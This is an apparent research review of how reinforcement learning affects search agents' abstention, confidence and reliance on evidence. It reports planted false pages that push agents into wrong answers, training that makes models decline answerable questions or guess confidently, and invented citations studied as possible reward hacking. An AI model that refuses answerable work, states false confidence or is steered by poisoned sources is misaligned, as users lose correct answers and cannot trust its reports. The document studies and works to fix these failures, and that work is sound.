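Yang and colleagues tested refusals under more controlled conditions. They took 1,114 multi-hop questions and identified the Wikipedia passage that stated each answer. For some tests, they deleted that passage, then searched repeatedly for other passages that revealed the answer and deleted those too. An agent that still gave an answer had to rely on memory or guess.

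When the prompt allowed it to abstain, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 47% of these questions. Yang and colleagues then trained it three times with the Search-R1 recipe. Within 100 steps, abstention had fallen to between 3% and 14%.

The 47% overstates how careful the original model was. Every model in this comparison abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often with the evidence deleted than with it in place. Some abstentions with the evidence in place were reasonable, because the searches often failed anyway, but most of the original model's abstentions were not a response to the deletion. RL removed a general tendency to abstain, which had prevented many wrong answers even though the model was not very accurate at detecting when evidence was missing.

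Another set of runs helps to separate reward from data. Here the training material included questions with deleted evidence, on which abstaining earned 1 point. A wrong answer cost a penalty λ, and declining an answerable question earned 0. Yang and colleagues kept the training material the same and varied only λ:

| Training | Abstention with evidence deleted |
|---|---|
| Exact-match reward, answerable questions only | 1.4% |
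| Deleted-evidence questions included, λ = 0 | 31.3% |
| Same, λ = 0.05 | 40.6% |
| Same, λ = 0.1 | 42.2% |
| Same, λ = 0.2 | 44.9% |

Most of the recovery came once the training included questions on which abstaining was correct, before any penalty for wrong answers was added. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* found a similar effect in mathematics. However, the runs in the lower four rows also included extra reward for finding the original source, so the recovery isn't purely an effect of data. The penalty then added as much as 14 points, and accuracy with intact evidence fell from 24.7% to 20.9%.

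Chance may account for some of these differences. Another run with λ = 0.1 reached only 32.5%, about ten points below the one in the table. But in agents first trained with SFT, removing the penalty also reduced abstention, from an average of 37.6% to 20.6%. The penalty therefore probably has an effect, although its size is uncertain.

### Eight copies of a false claim

Yang and colleagues also left the true passage in place and added short pages containing a false answer. In one test, the Search-R1 agent had to find the year in which William Flannery's client, for whom he worked as an architect, entered publishing. The client was William Randolph Hearst, who entered publishing in 1887. Eight added pages, each worded differently, gave the year as 1890. The agent searched once, received three of these pages and answered 1890. It never looked up Hearst, whose own page had the right year.

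The researchers counted how often an agent switched to the false answer on questions it had previously answered correctly. With eight copies, untrained Qwen models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters switched on roughly 60% of these questions, and an untrained Llama model switched on 70%. The problem therefore doesn't require RL or a small model.

Search-R1 switched its answer 66% of the time, four to five points more than the model it was trained from. This is weak evidence for Yang and colleagues' conclusion that RL amplifies the problem. The original model had initially answered only about 200 questions correctly, and Search-R1 had answered a different, larger set correctly, so a five-point gap could be chance. The gap was ten points in a second evaluation, but with Llama the exact-match reward slightly reduced switching, from 70.0% to 66.7%.

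A breakdown by whether the agent had found the true passage is more informative. These figures are for eight copies, and the last column follows from the others:

| Agent | Found the true passage | Switched if it found it | Switched if it missed it | Switched overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 20% | 31% | 70% | 62% |
| After exact-match RL | 31% | 34% | 82% | 67% |

After RL, the agent found the true passage more often, but when it missed that passage, it was more likely to accept the false answer. These effects partly cancel, so comparing only the overall rates would hide both. If the trained agent had found the true passage as rarely as the original model did, it would have switched to the false answer about 72% of the time.

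The false pages worked mainly by filling the top search results and making the agent stop searching early. Search-R1 averaged 2.49 searches per question without the false pages and 1.89 with them. Requiring at least three searches made it find the true passage more than twice as often, but it still switched answers on 55.5% of the questions. Some of its extra searches only looked up the false answer.

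Fixing this required both better examples and a better reward. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned an agent on about 3,600 searches in which a larger model, given hints, had found the true passage. This reduced switching from 59% to 47%, and RL with their new reward then reduced it to 29%. With the same RL but no fine-tuning, the rate was 69%. Before fine-tuning, the agent hardly ever searched past the false pages, so RL had little good behaviour to reinforce.

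### Why a small reward for refusing can go wrong

One obvious way to discourage guessing is to score a wrong answer below a refusal. If the penalty for a wrong answer is λ, an agent should in theory answer whenever its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 0.1, that cut-off is 9%, so the agent should still attempt nearly every question. But when Yang and colleagues used this penalty with ordinary GRPO, the agent was declining 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 training steps.

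The explanation is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an agent attempts a hard question eight times, refusing twice and answering wrongly six times. The average reward is −0.75λ and the standard deviation is about 0.43λ. A refusal therefore scores 0.75λ/0.43λ = +1.73, because the penalty λ cancels.

| Attempts in the group | Penalty | Right | Refusal | Wrong |
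|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 refusals, 6 wrong | 0.1 | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 refusals, 6 wrong | 1 | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 right, 2 refusals, 5 wrong | 0.1 | +2.63 | −0.18 | −0.46 |
| 1 right, 2 refusals, 5 wrong | 1 | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |

The size of the penalty for wrong answers matters when at least one attempt is right, and a small penalty then slightly discourages refusals. When every attempt fails, any penalty above zero encourages refusals by the same amount. An agent that can't yet search well fails every attempt on many questions, so it learns to refuse before it learns to search.

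Once refusals are common, training can also teach the agent the wrong cut-off for answering. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analysed groups of attempts in which only one gives an answer and the rest decline. In a group of 16, that answer scores +3.87 if it is right and −3.87 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. Training then encourages answering only if answers are right more than 50% of the time, even if the developer intended a cut-off of 9%.

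This probably explains why a refusal reward of 0.05 ruined the agent that Zhang, Fan and colleagues trained from scratch. Their algorithm used the same kind of normalisation, and without a refusal reward, even their best agents trained from scratch got just under half of the test questions right. The agents that began with SFT solved more questions from the start, so fewer of their groups would have failed completely.

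Removing the normalisation removes only some of the danger. Che and colleagues show that the training signal for choosing between answering and declining is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the model answers. This is 0.25 when P is 0.5 and about 0.001 when P is 0.001, so a model that almost never answers gets almost no signal that answering would earn more reward. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because its pull towards the starting model shrinks by the same factor.

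Che and colleagues tested this on short factual questions without search, using an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They mixed questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could answer with harder ones, so that answering everything would lose points on average. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering, measured on 500 of the easier questions, fell from almost 1 to below 0.01. When the researchers forced it to respond, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones, so training on the hard questions had caused it to refuse both.

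The average reward rises during such a collapse because a refusal scores 0 and the earlier answers averaged below 0. A developer who watched only the reward would think training was going well. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, collapsed just as quickly but started answering again after more than 6,000 steps, long after most developers would have stopped training.

### Ways to prevent the collapse

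BAPO controls when a refusal earns anything. Early in training, Liu and colleagues leave the bonus off unless refusals fall below 5% of responses. They switch it on fully once accuracy on a validation set has stopped improving. Even then, they withhold it if the agent's attempts at a question produce many different answers, which they take as a sign that it is still exploring. Tests on a 3-billion-parameter model show how much these rules matter:

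| Bonus for "I don't know" | Accuracy | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every refusal | 30.6% | 53.1% |
| 0.5 only when all attempts fail | 37.8% | 35.2% |
| Same, with rules on timing and variety | 44.8% | 16.8% |

The refusals that remained were reasonably well chosen. About three-quarters were on questions that the agent trained only for correctness got wrong.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues instead adjust the refusal reward to each question. They estimate the agent's chance p of answering correctly and set the reward for refusing to 1 − p^γ, where γ is between 0 and 1 and is called the courage factor. With γ = 0.2, refusing a question with p = 0.3 earns 1 − 0.79 = 0.21, less than the 0.3 that an attempt earns on average. By this formula, refusing becomes the better choice when p is below about 0.25. They also lower the reward for refusing whenever the agent refuses more often than expected,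 which helps prevent a collapse.

After SFT, this method produced 52.9% right answers and 27.9% wrong ones. A fixed reward of 0.2 produced almost the same share of wrong answers, 27.3%, but only 48.8% right ones. The adjusted reward also prevented the collapse that occurred when training from scratch. Its main drawbacks are that it needs an extra pass through the training questions to estimate p, and some trial and error to choose γ.

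However, the behaviour didn't carry over to another test. When Yang and colleagues ran the agent that Zhang, Fan and colleagues had released, it never explicitly declined to answer a question whose evidence had been deleted. In a check of about half of these runs, it guessed wrongly in 27% and was still asking for another search when it reached the limit of four in 60%. The original training had allowed up to 20 steps, so the agent may have needed more searches before it would give up. But even with a limit of eight, it declined fewer than 1% of the questions.

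Yang and colleagues fix this by subtracting the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. In the example with two refusals and six wrong answers, a refusal then scores 0.075 when the penalty is 0.1 and 0.75 when it is 1, so the penalty the developer chooses affects the score again. Combined with the fine-tuning on searches that reached the true passage, this raised average precision on seven ordinary question sets to 47%, from 37% with an exact-match reward. Accuracy fell from 36.5% to 34.9%.

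Che and colleagues propose a more basic change, removing refusal as an option during training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the developer hides answers whose confidence is below a cut-off when the system is in use. The reward combines correctness with a Brier score, as in the method of Damani and colleagues, but gives correctness more weight so that the model can't gain by giving a bad answer with low confidence. In experiments on short questions, accuracy, calibration and the share of answers above the cut-off all improved. However, the researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the results don't show that it would state its doubts accurately in words.

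Xuan and colleagues had already rewarded search agents for stating their confidence accurately, and reduced expected calibration error by up to 68% across three Qwen models. Their agents state their confidence only with the final answer. *DualStake* (2026) also has agents state it after every search, which could show whether an agent becomes overconfident as soon as it reads the first results or only when it commits to an answer.

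### Model size, Wikipedia and the prompt

Studies of refusals in search agents applied RL only to models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, nearly all from the Qwen2.5 family. Larger models may be better at noticing that a search has failed. But BAPO helped models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters by similar amounts, and the 32-billion-parameter model was no better than the 7-billion one at resisting repeated false claims. Size alone may not solve the problem, but these results are weak evidence about commercial agents, which are much larger and learn from more varied rewards.

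The search setting was also simple. The agents could usually make only three or four searches in an old copy of Wikipedia, and most of the questions required combining two or more facts. Wikipedia seldom repeats one false claim across many pages, so Yang and colleagues had to write such pages themselves. On the live web, an agent could find more independent sources but would also find more copied errors.

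The prompt may be the biggest limitation of these findings. Search-R1 abstained on 0.2% of the questions with deleted evidence when it used its own prompt, which doesn't mention declining to answer. When Yang and colleagues gave the same agent a prompt that allowed abstention, the rate rose to 36.6%. But a model that they trained with the permissive prompt and an exact-match reward abstained on only 1.4% after training. A likely reason is that RL can discourage only the responses that a model produces during training. Search-R1 rarely abstained during training, so RL did little to discourage abstention, and a different prompt could bring it back.

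The prompt matters just as much before RL. When the prompt didn't invite them to say "I don't know", the models Liu and colleagues tested answered every question before RL, so RL had no refusals to remove. A company that never tells its search agent it may decline to answer could therefore see no change in refusals after RL, even if RL had made the agent much less willing to admit ignorance when asked to.

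## How to separate the two causes

Comparing a model before and after a training stage can't separate the effects of reward and data, because both change at once. Naboulsi (2026) faced this problem in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, which compared 12 open models at successive stages of training. The odds that a response contained an invented citation were 10 times the base model's after SFT, 17 times after DPO, and still 17 times after the final stage. Most of the rise therefore came before RL, but Naboulsi concluded that showing whether the reward causes fabrication would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

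*KARL* (2026), which trains models to recognise the limits of their knowledge, reports that supervised fine-tuning and RL with a correctness-only reward each eliminated refusals. A loss of refusals after RL is therefore weak evidence that RL was necessary.

### The crossed experiment

A developer could separate the two causes by training four copies of one model. Two copies would earn points only for correct answers, and the other two would also lose 0.1 points for each wrong answer. Within each pair, one copy would train on ordinary questions and the other on a mixture of ordinary and unanswerable questions. All four would earn 0 for "I don't know" and have the same prompt, algorithm and length of training.

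The developer should then test all the copies on the same frozen search results, in either of two ways. The developer can give every copy the same saved passages and ask only for an answer, so that any difference comes from how the copies respond to the evidence. Or the developer can have each copy search a saved collection in which a given query always returns the same passages, which also measures how well the copies search. Both tests are useful, because training can improve an agent's searches while making it more likely to guess when they fail. Yang and colleagues built a server that suits the second test. It can add or hide documents for a single request without changing the rest of a 21-million-passage collection.

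Let W(r, d) be the number of confidently wrong answers per 100 test questions. Here r is 0 for the correctness-only reward and 1 for the reward with a penalty, and d is 0 for ordinary questions and 1 for the mixture. Then:

*effect of reward = W(0,0) − W(1,0)*

*effect of data = W(0,0) − W(0,1)*

*interaction = W(1,0) + W(0,1) − W(0,0) − W(1,1)*

The interaction is the extra reduction from changing both factors, beyond the sum of their separate effects. In this example, with invented numbers, each change does little alone:

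| Confidently wrong answers per 100 | Ordinary questions | Mixture with unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only reward | 40 | 36 |
| Penalty for wrong answers | 37 | 12 |

The effect of reward is 3, the effect of data is 4, and the interaction is 37 + 36 − 40 − 12 = 21. These add up to the total reduction of 28.

A result like this is plausible. Suppose that after a failed search, a guess at an ordinary question has a 20% chance of being right. In the mixture, 70% of the questions that reach this point are unanswerable, and the model can't tell which. Its chance of being right falls to 0.3 × 20% = 6%. The expected reward for guessing is then:

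| Expected reward for a guess | Ordinary questions | Mixture with unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only reward | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 0.12 | −0.034 |

Since declining earns 0, guessing is the better choice in every case except the one with both changes.

The developer should also record right answers and refusals, because a copy that declined every question would give no confidently wrong answers. Testing the starting model would show whether training created the errors or failed to remove them. The experiment would cover only one kind of data, the questions used in RL. To test the effect of example answers, the developer could instead vary the share of refusals in an SFT stage before RL.

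Two teams (Zhang, Fan and colleagues; Yang and colleagues) have run partial versions of this design, but neither tested all four conditions while keeping everything else equal.

### Why there is no single percentage for each cause

In the invented example, the reward's share of the 28-point reduction depends on which change the developer makes first. If the developer changes the reward first, 3 points are attributed to the reward and 25 to the data. If the developer changes the data first, 24 are attributed to the reward and 4 to the data. Averaging the two orders gives 13.5 for the reward and 14.5 for the data, but averaging is a convention, and nothing in the experiment justifies choosing it over another way of dividing the reduction.

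If you start from the best version, restoring the old reward adds 24 wrong answers and restoring the old questions adds 25, so each cause seems to explain almost 90% of the problem. The percentages add up to far more than 100 because either change alone undoes most of the improvement.

The interaction also depends on whether it is calculated from differences or ratios. Suppose each change alone cuts wrong answers from 40 to 20, and both together cut them to 10. The formula uses differences and gives an interaction of −10, but the ratios show no interaction, because each change halves the errors whether or not the developer has made the other. A larger penalty or a different share of unanswerable questions would change all these numbers. The four results are more informative than any split calculated from them.

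Measuring an interaction takes more training runs than measuring a simple effect. Yang and colleagues report that abstention varied by ±3.3 points across three runs of their method. If that is the standard deviation, an interaction calculated from one run per cell would have a standard deviation of 6.6 points, because it combines four uncertain results. That is small enough to detect an interaction of 21 points. Five runs per cell would reduce it to about 3 points, which is still too large to detect an interaction of 5 points clearly.

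### What can spoil the comparison

The starting model may already have the habit that the experiment is meant to produce. Many experiments, including Xie and colleagues' same-data comparison of SFT, GRPO and DPO, start with a model that has already been through RL. A model labelled "base" may have the habit too. When Naboulsi asked for citations, the share of responses with an invented citation fell in three base models but rose from 48% to 72% in a fourth, Qwen2.5-72B, which behaved like a post-trained model. Naboulsi couldn't explain this, but the model's pretraining may have included instructions and example answers, as Olmo 3's did. The safest choice would be a model with public training data, taken from a stage before any RL. It might need a short SFT stage to learn to search, which all four copies should share.

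The examples used in that stage can pass on another model's habits. Zhang, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned their agent on searches by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. If RL had taught the model that wrote the examples to guess, an agent trained on them could learn to guess too, and the guessing would seem to come from the data rather than from RL. Having the starting model write its own examples avoids this and can also protect accuracy. Xie and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on the original answers to school mathematics problems lowered its accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while fine-tuning it on its own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%.

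But a weak model may write poor training examples. When Yang and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model write its own examples instead of using a 32-billion-parameter teacher, the trained agent switched to a repeated false answer on 52% of the questions it had answered correctly without the false pages, compared with 29% when the teacher wrote them. The smaller model also produced fewer usable examples, so their quality may not explain the whole difference.

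The choice of training questions can remove part of the effect before the experiment starts. Zhang, Fan and colleagues dropped questions that their model answered correctly every time or never. This saves computing time, because under GRPO the model learns nothing from such questions if only correctness counts. However, the questions it never answers correctly are the ones it most needs to learn to decline, and it could learn from them if refusing were rewarded. The developer should therefore use the same filter for all four copies, or no filter at all.

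Adding unanswerable questions can also change which responses are rewarded. Yang and colleagues rewarded abstention only when they had deleted the evidence, so adding these questions also gave the agent a new way to get reward. This may be a sensible way to train a search agent, but it changes the training data and the reward at the same time. The crossed experiment avoids this problem by giving "I don't know" the same score everywhere.

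Additional rewards cause a similar problem if they differ between copies. Zhang, Fan and colleagues scored citations as well as answers, giving a weight of 3 to how well the cited passages covered the evidence and 2 to the answer or refusal. An algorithm that rescales rewards, as GRPO does, can also change the effective size of a penalty.

The prompt can matter as much as the training. Naboulsi asked 900 questions under several prompts, without a search engine, and estimated how often each group of models invented citations:

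| Responses with an invented citation | Base models | Post-trained models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 9.0% | 34.2% | 25 points |
| Prompt asks for citations | 0.8% | 73.7% | 73 points |

A researcher who used only one of these prompts would find a training effect of either 25 or 73 points. The base models often ignored the request and cited nothing, so their very low rate doesn't show that they were careful. Under a third prompt, which included a statement that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, the share of responses with any citation fell from 68% to 32% across all the models. Researchers should therefore test every copy in the crossed experiment twice, once with permission to abstain and once without. The training prompt should also permit abstention, because RL can only reward or discourage refusals that occur during training.

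Automatic graders can distort a comparison by making more mistakes in one condition than in another. Naboulsi first looked up each citation in databases and accepted any apparent match as real. Some matches were wrong, and this error was most likely to affect responses to the prompt that asked for citations. Rechecking nearly 7,000 citations changed one of the main results. The gap between asking post-trained models for citations and asking them only for a long answer rose from 13 to 28 points. To catch such errors, people should check a sample of answers from each condition without knowing which copy wrote them.

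Different measures of confidence can also give opposite results. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions with and without the chat template:

| Measure of confidence | ECE without template | ECE with template |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Probability that the answer is "true" | 0.280 | 0.233 |
| Stated percentage | 0.649 | 0.513 |
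| Stated phrase, such as "very high" | 0.377 | 0.441 |

The template improved calibration on two measures and worsened it on the other two, so the developer should choose the main measure before training and report the others as well.

### Does the model lack a signal, or fail to voice it?

A model may be unable to distinguish a wrong answer from a right one, or it may carry a signal of its error that doesn't affect whether it answers or how it words the answer. To investigate this, researchers can collect right and wrong answers and use AUROC to measure how well various signals separate them. These signals can include token confidence, how often repeated attempts agree, and the output of a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right.

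| Internal signals | Stated confidence | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC near 0.5 | AUROC near 0.5 | No signal that the tests can detect |
| AUROC well above 0.5 | AUROC near 0.5 | The model has a signal but doesn't voice it |
| AUROC well above 0.5 | AUROC well above 0.5, but high ECE | The model voices the signal on the wrong scale |

In an extreme case of the wrong scale, a model might state 99% confidence in every right answer and 95% in every wrong one. If half its answers are right, its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its ECE is 0.47. A developer could fix this by hiding every answer with confidence below 97%. In a less clear-cut, real case, Xie and colleagues asked Gemma 3 4B whether its answers to trivia questions were correct and used the probability of "Yes" as its confidence. The AUROC was 0.775, which is useful, but the ECE was 0.411.

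Probes need controls because they may detect hard questions rather than wrong answers. Naboulsi trained a probe to tell real citations from invented ones, using the internal activity of Tülu 3 8B as the model wrote them. On citations from other questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.886. A second probe, trained to predict a rough measure of question difficulty, scored only 0.522 on the same task, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the result.

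A third probe, trained on ordinary true and false statements, did no better than chance on the citations. A low score from one probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a signal. A high score shows that researchers can extract the information, but not that the model uses it.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters decide whether to answer a question. Before a model wrote anything, they compared its score for the most likely first token of an answer with its score for the most likely first token of a refusal. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, but the models still leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones.

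Nguyen and colleagues traced the choice between answering and abstaining to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the model's total. Components in earlier layers pushed towards an answer, and later ones pushed against it, often too weakly. The researchers then trained a small classifier on the activity of these components. It made the correct choice 12 percentage points more often than the model did, and it wrongly abstained less than half as often. The models evidently contained useful information that they did not use when deciding whether to answer.

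If the model has no internal signal that its answer may be wrong, the likely causes are gaps in the training facts or weak search results. Changing the reward could then make the model decline to answer more often, but not on the right questions. If the model has the signal but doesn't express it, the cause could be either reinforcement learning or training data, because a model could learn to ignore the signal from a reward for guessing or from example answers that never express doubt.

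### Components that raise stated confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce high stated confidence in wrong answers. They studied two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, each with about 3 billion parameters. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced wrong answers with correct ones in the text the model had to rate and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. They selected cases in which this sharply reduced the model's preference for high numbers over low ones, then traced which components were responsible.

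Removing a specific set of connections between components, fewer than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. The components involved were mainly in the middle and later layers and were largely the same across three sets of questions.

Zhao and colleagues then weakened the effect of the ten most important components while the model was rating its confidence. They estimated how the components' activity differed between the original and corrected answers, and subtracted part of that difference. The table shows the best result from several strengths of this intervention:

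| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Short factual questions | 0.570 | 0.020 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Short factual questions | 0.492 | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Short factual questions | 0.647 | 0.068 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Multiple-choice exam | 0.171 | 0.074 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Multiple-choice exam | 0.281 | 0.188 |

This is strong evidence that the components help cause high stated confidence, but weaker evidence that the intervention helped the models recognise their errors, because lowering every rating can also reduce the ECE. On the short questions, a standard formula that only rescales the stated numbers gave Llama an ECE of 0.008, slightly better than the intervention's.

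A control experiment shows that the components don't detect whether an answer is true. For example, Qwen had answered that Henry Feilden was an architect, when he was a politician. Across many such questions, replacing the model's answer with the correct one reduced its preference for high numbers by 8.5 units. Replacing it with another plausible but wrong answer, such as "priest", reduced the preference by 7.7 units, and an unrelated phrase such as "board game" had a similar effect. The model seems to have been confident in an answer because it had given that answer, whether or not it was right.

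The extra confidence that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found in answers presented as the model's own may reflect a similar bias. They asked for the model's confidence in each of the four options on a multiple-choice exam. Since only one option can be right, the four figures should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers measured confidence, the average total was 135% to 243% when the answers were presented as the user's and 198% to 315% when they were presented as the model's own.

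If the models were simply trying to agree with the user, we would expect the opposite result. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence rating may also be a simple remedy. It improved calibration in nearly every comparison, although the totals above 100% show that the models were still overconfident.

Neither study identifies the training cause. Zhao and colleagues examined only finished models. They suggest that post-training may strengthen the bias and propose looking for the same components in the base model and after each training stage, which would show when the components became important. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned models, but fine-tuning had changed both the examples and the objective. Separating the effects of reward and data would still require the crossed experiment.

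### What outsiders can test

Researchers outside a company can't change how it trained a model, but they can change what the model reads and what they ask it to do. The easiest test is to ask the same questions with search on and off. Both runs should be on the same day and use the same model setting, because companies update their products often. Even then, turning on search may change the hidden instructions or switch to another model.

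Replaying saved pages gives more control than live search. Researchers turn search off, paste the same passages into every prompt, and compare three versions of them: the original, one without the answer, and one with a false answer. If the model is just as confident without the answer, its confidence doesn't depend much on the evidence. The true and false versions should have identical wording except for the answer, so that differences in style don't reveal which one is false.

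Yang and colleagues tested open search agents with matched pages in this way. Eight pages with a true claim raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%, while eight with a false claim lowered it to 5–9%. Both sets of pages reduced the number of searches Search-R1 made by about the same amount. The agent apparently stopped because it had found an answer, whether or not the answer was true.

A stated penalty can reveal whether the model has a usable signal of doubt. Suppose that a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong. The researchers then tell it that a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, and it declines 30 questions. These invented results show two possible outcomes:

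| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated penalty | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| Penalty, with a useful signal | 55 | 15 | 30 | 79% |
| Penalty, without one | 42 | 28 | 30 | 60% |

If precision rises, the model can identify some of its weaker answers but normally gives them anyway. If it doesn't, the model may lack a signal for which answers are weak, or may fail to use the one it has. This test measures how the model responds to an instruction, so it can't show whether the model's training included a similar penalty.

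Outsiders can also check whether a product is overconfident in its own answers. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, its confidence was 8 to 22 percentage points higher for answers presented as its own. Anyone with ordinary access to a chatbot can test its stated confidence, but measuring token confidence requires output probabilities, which some companies withhold.

None of these tests can separate the effects of reward and data in a closed product. Outsiders usually can't even compare the model with its base version, and comparing different companies' products doesn't help, because they differ in far more than their training rewards.

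Developers have the intermediate checkpoints, training questions, reward scores and search logs. They can count how many examples contain a refusal, check whether refusing ever earned a higher reward than answering, and see at which stage refusals became rarer. To find out why they did, a company could return to the last checkpoint before RL and train the four versions from there.
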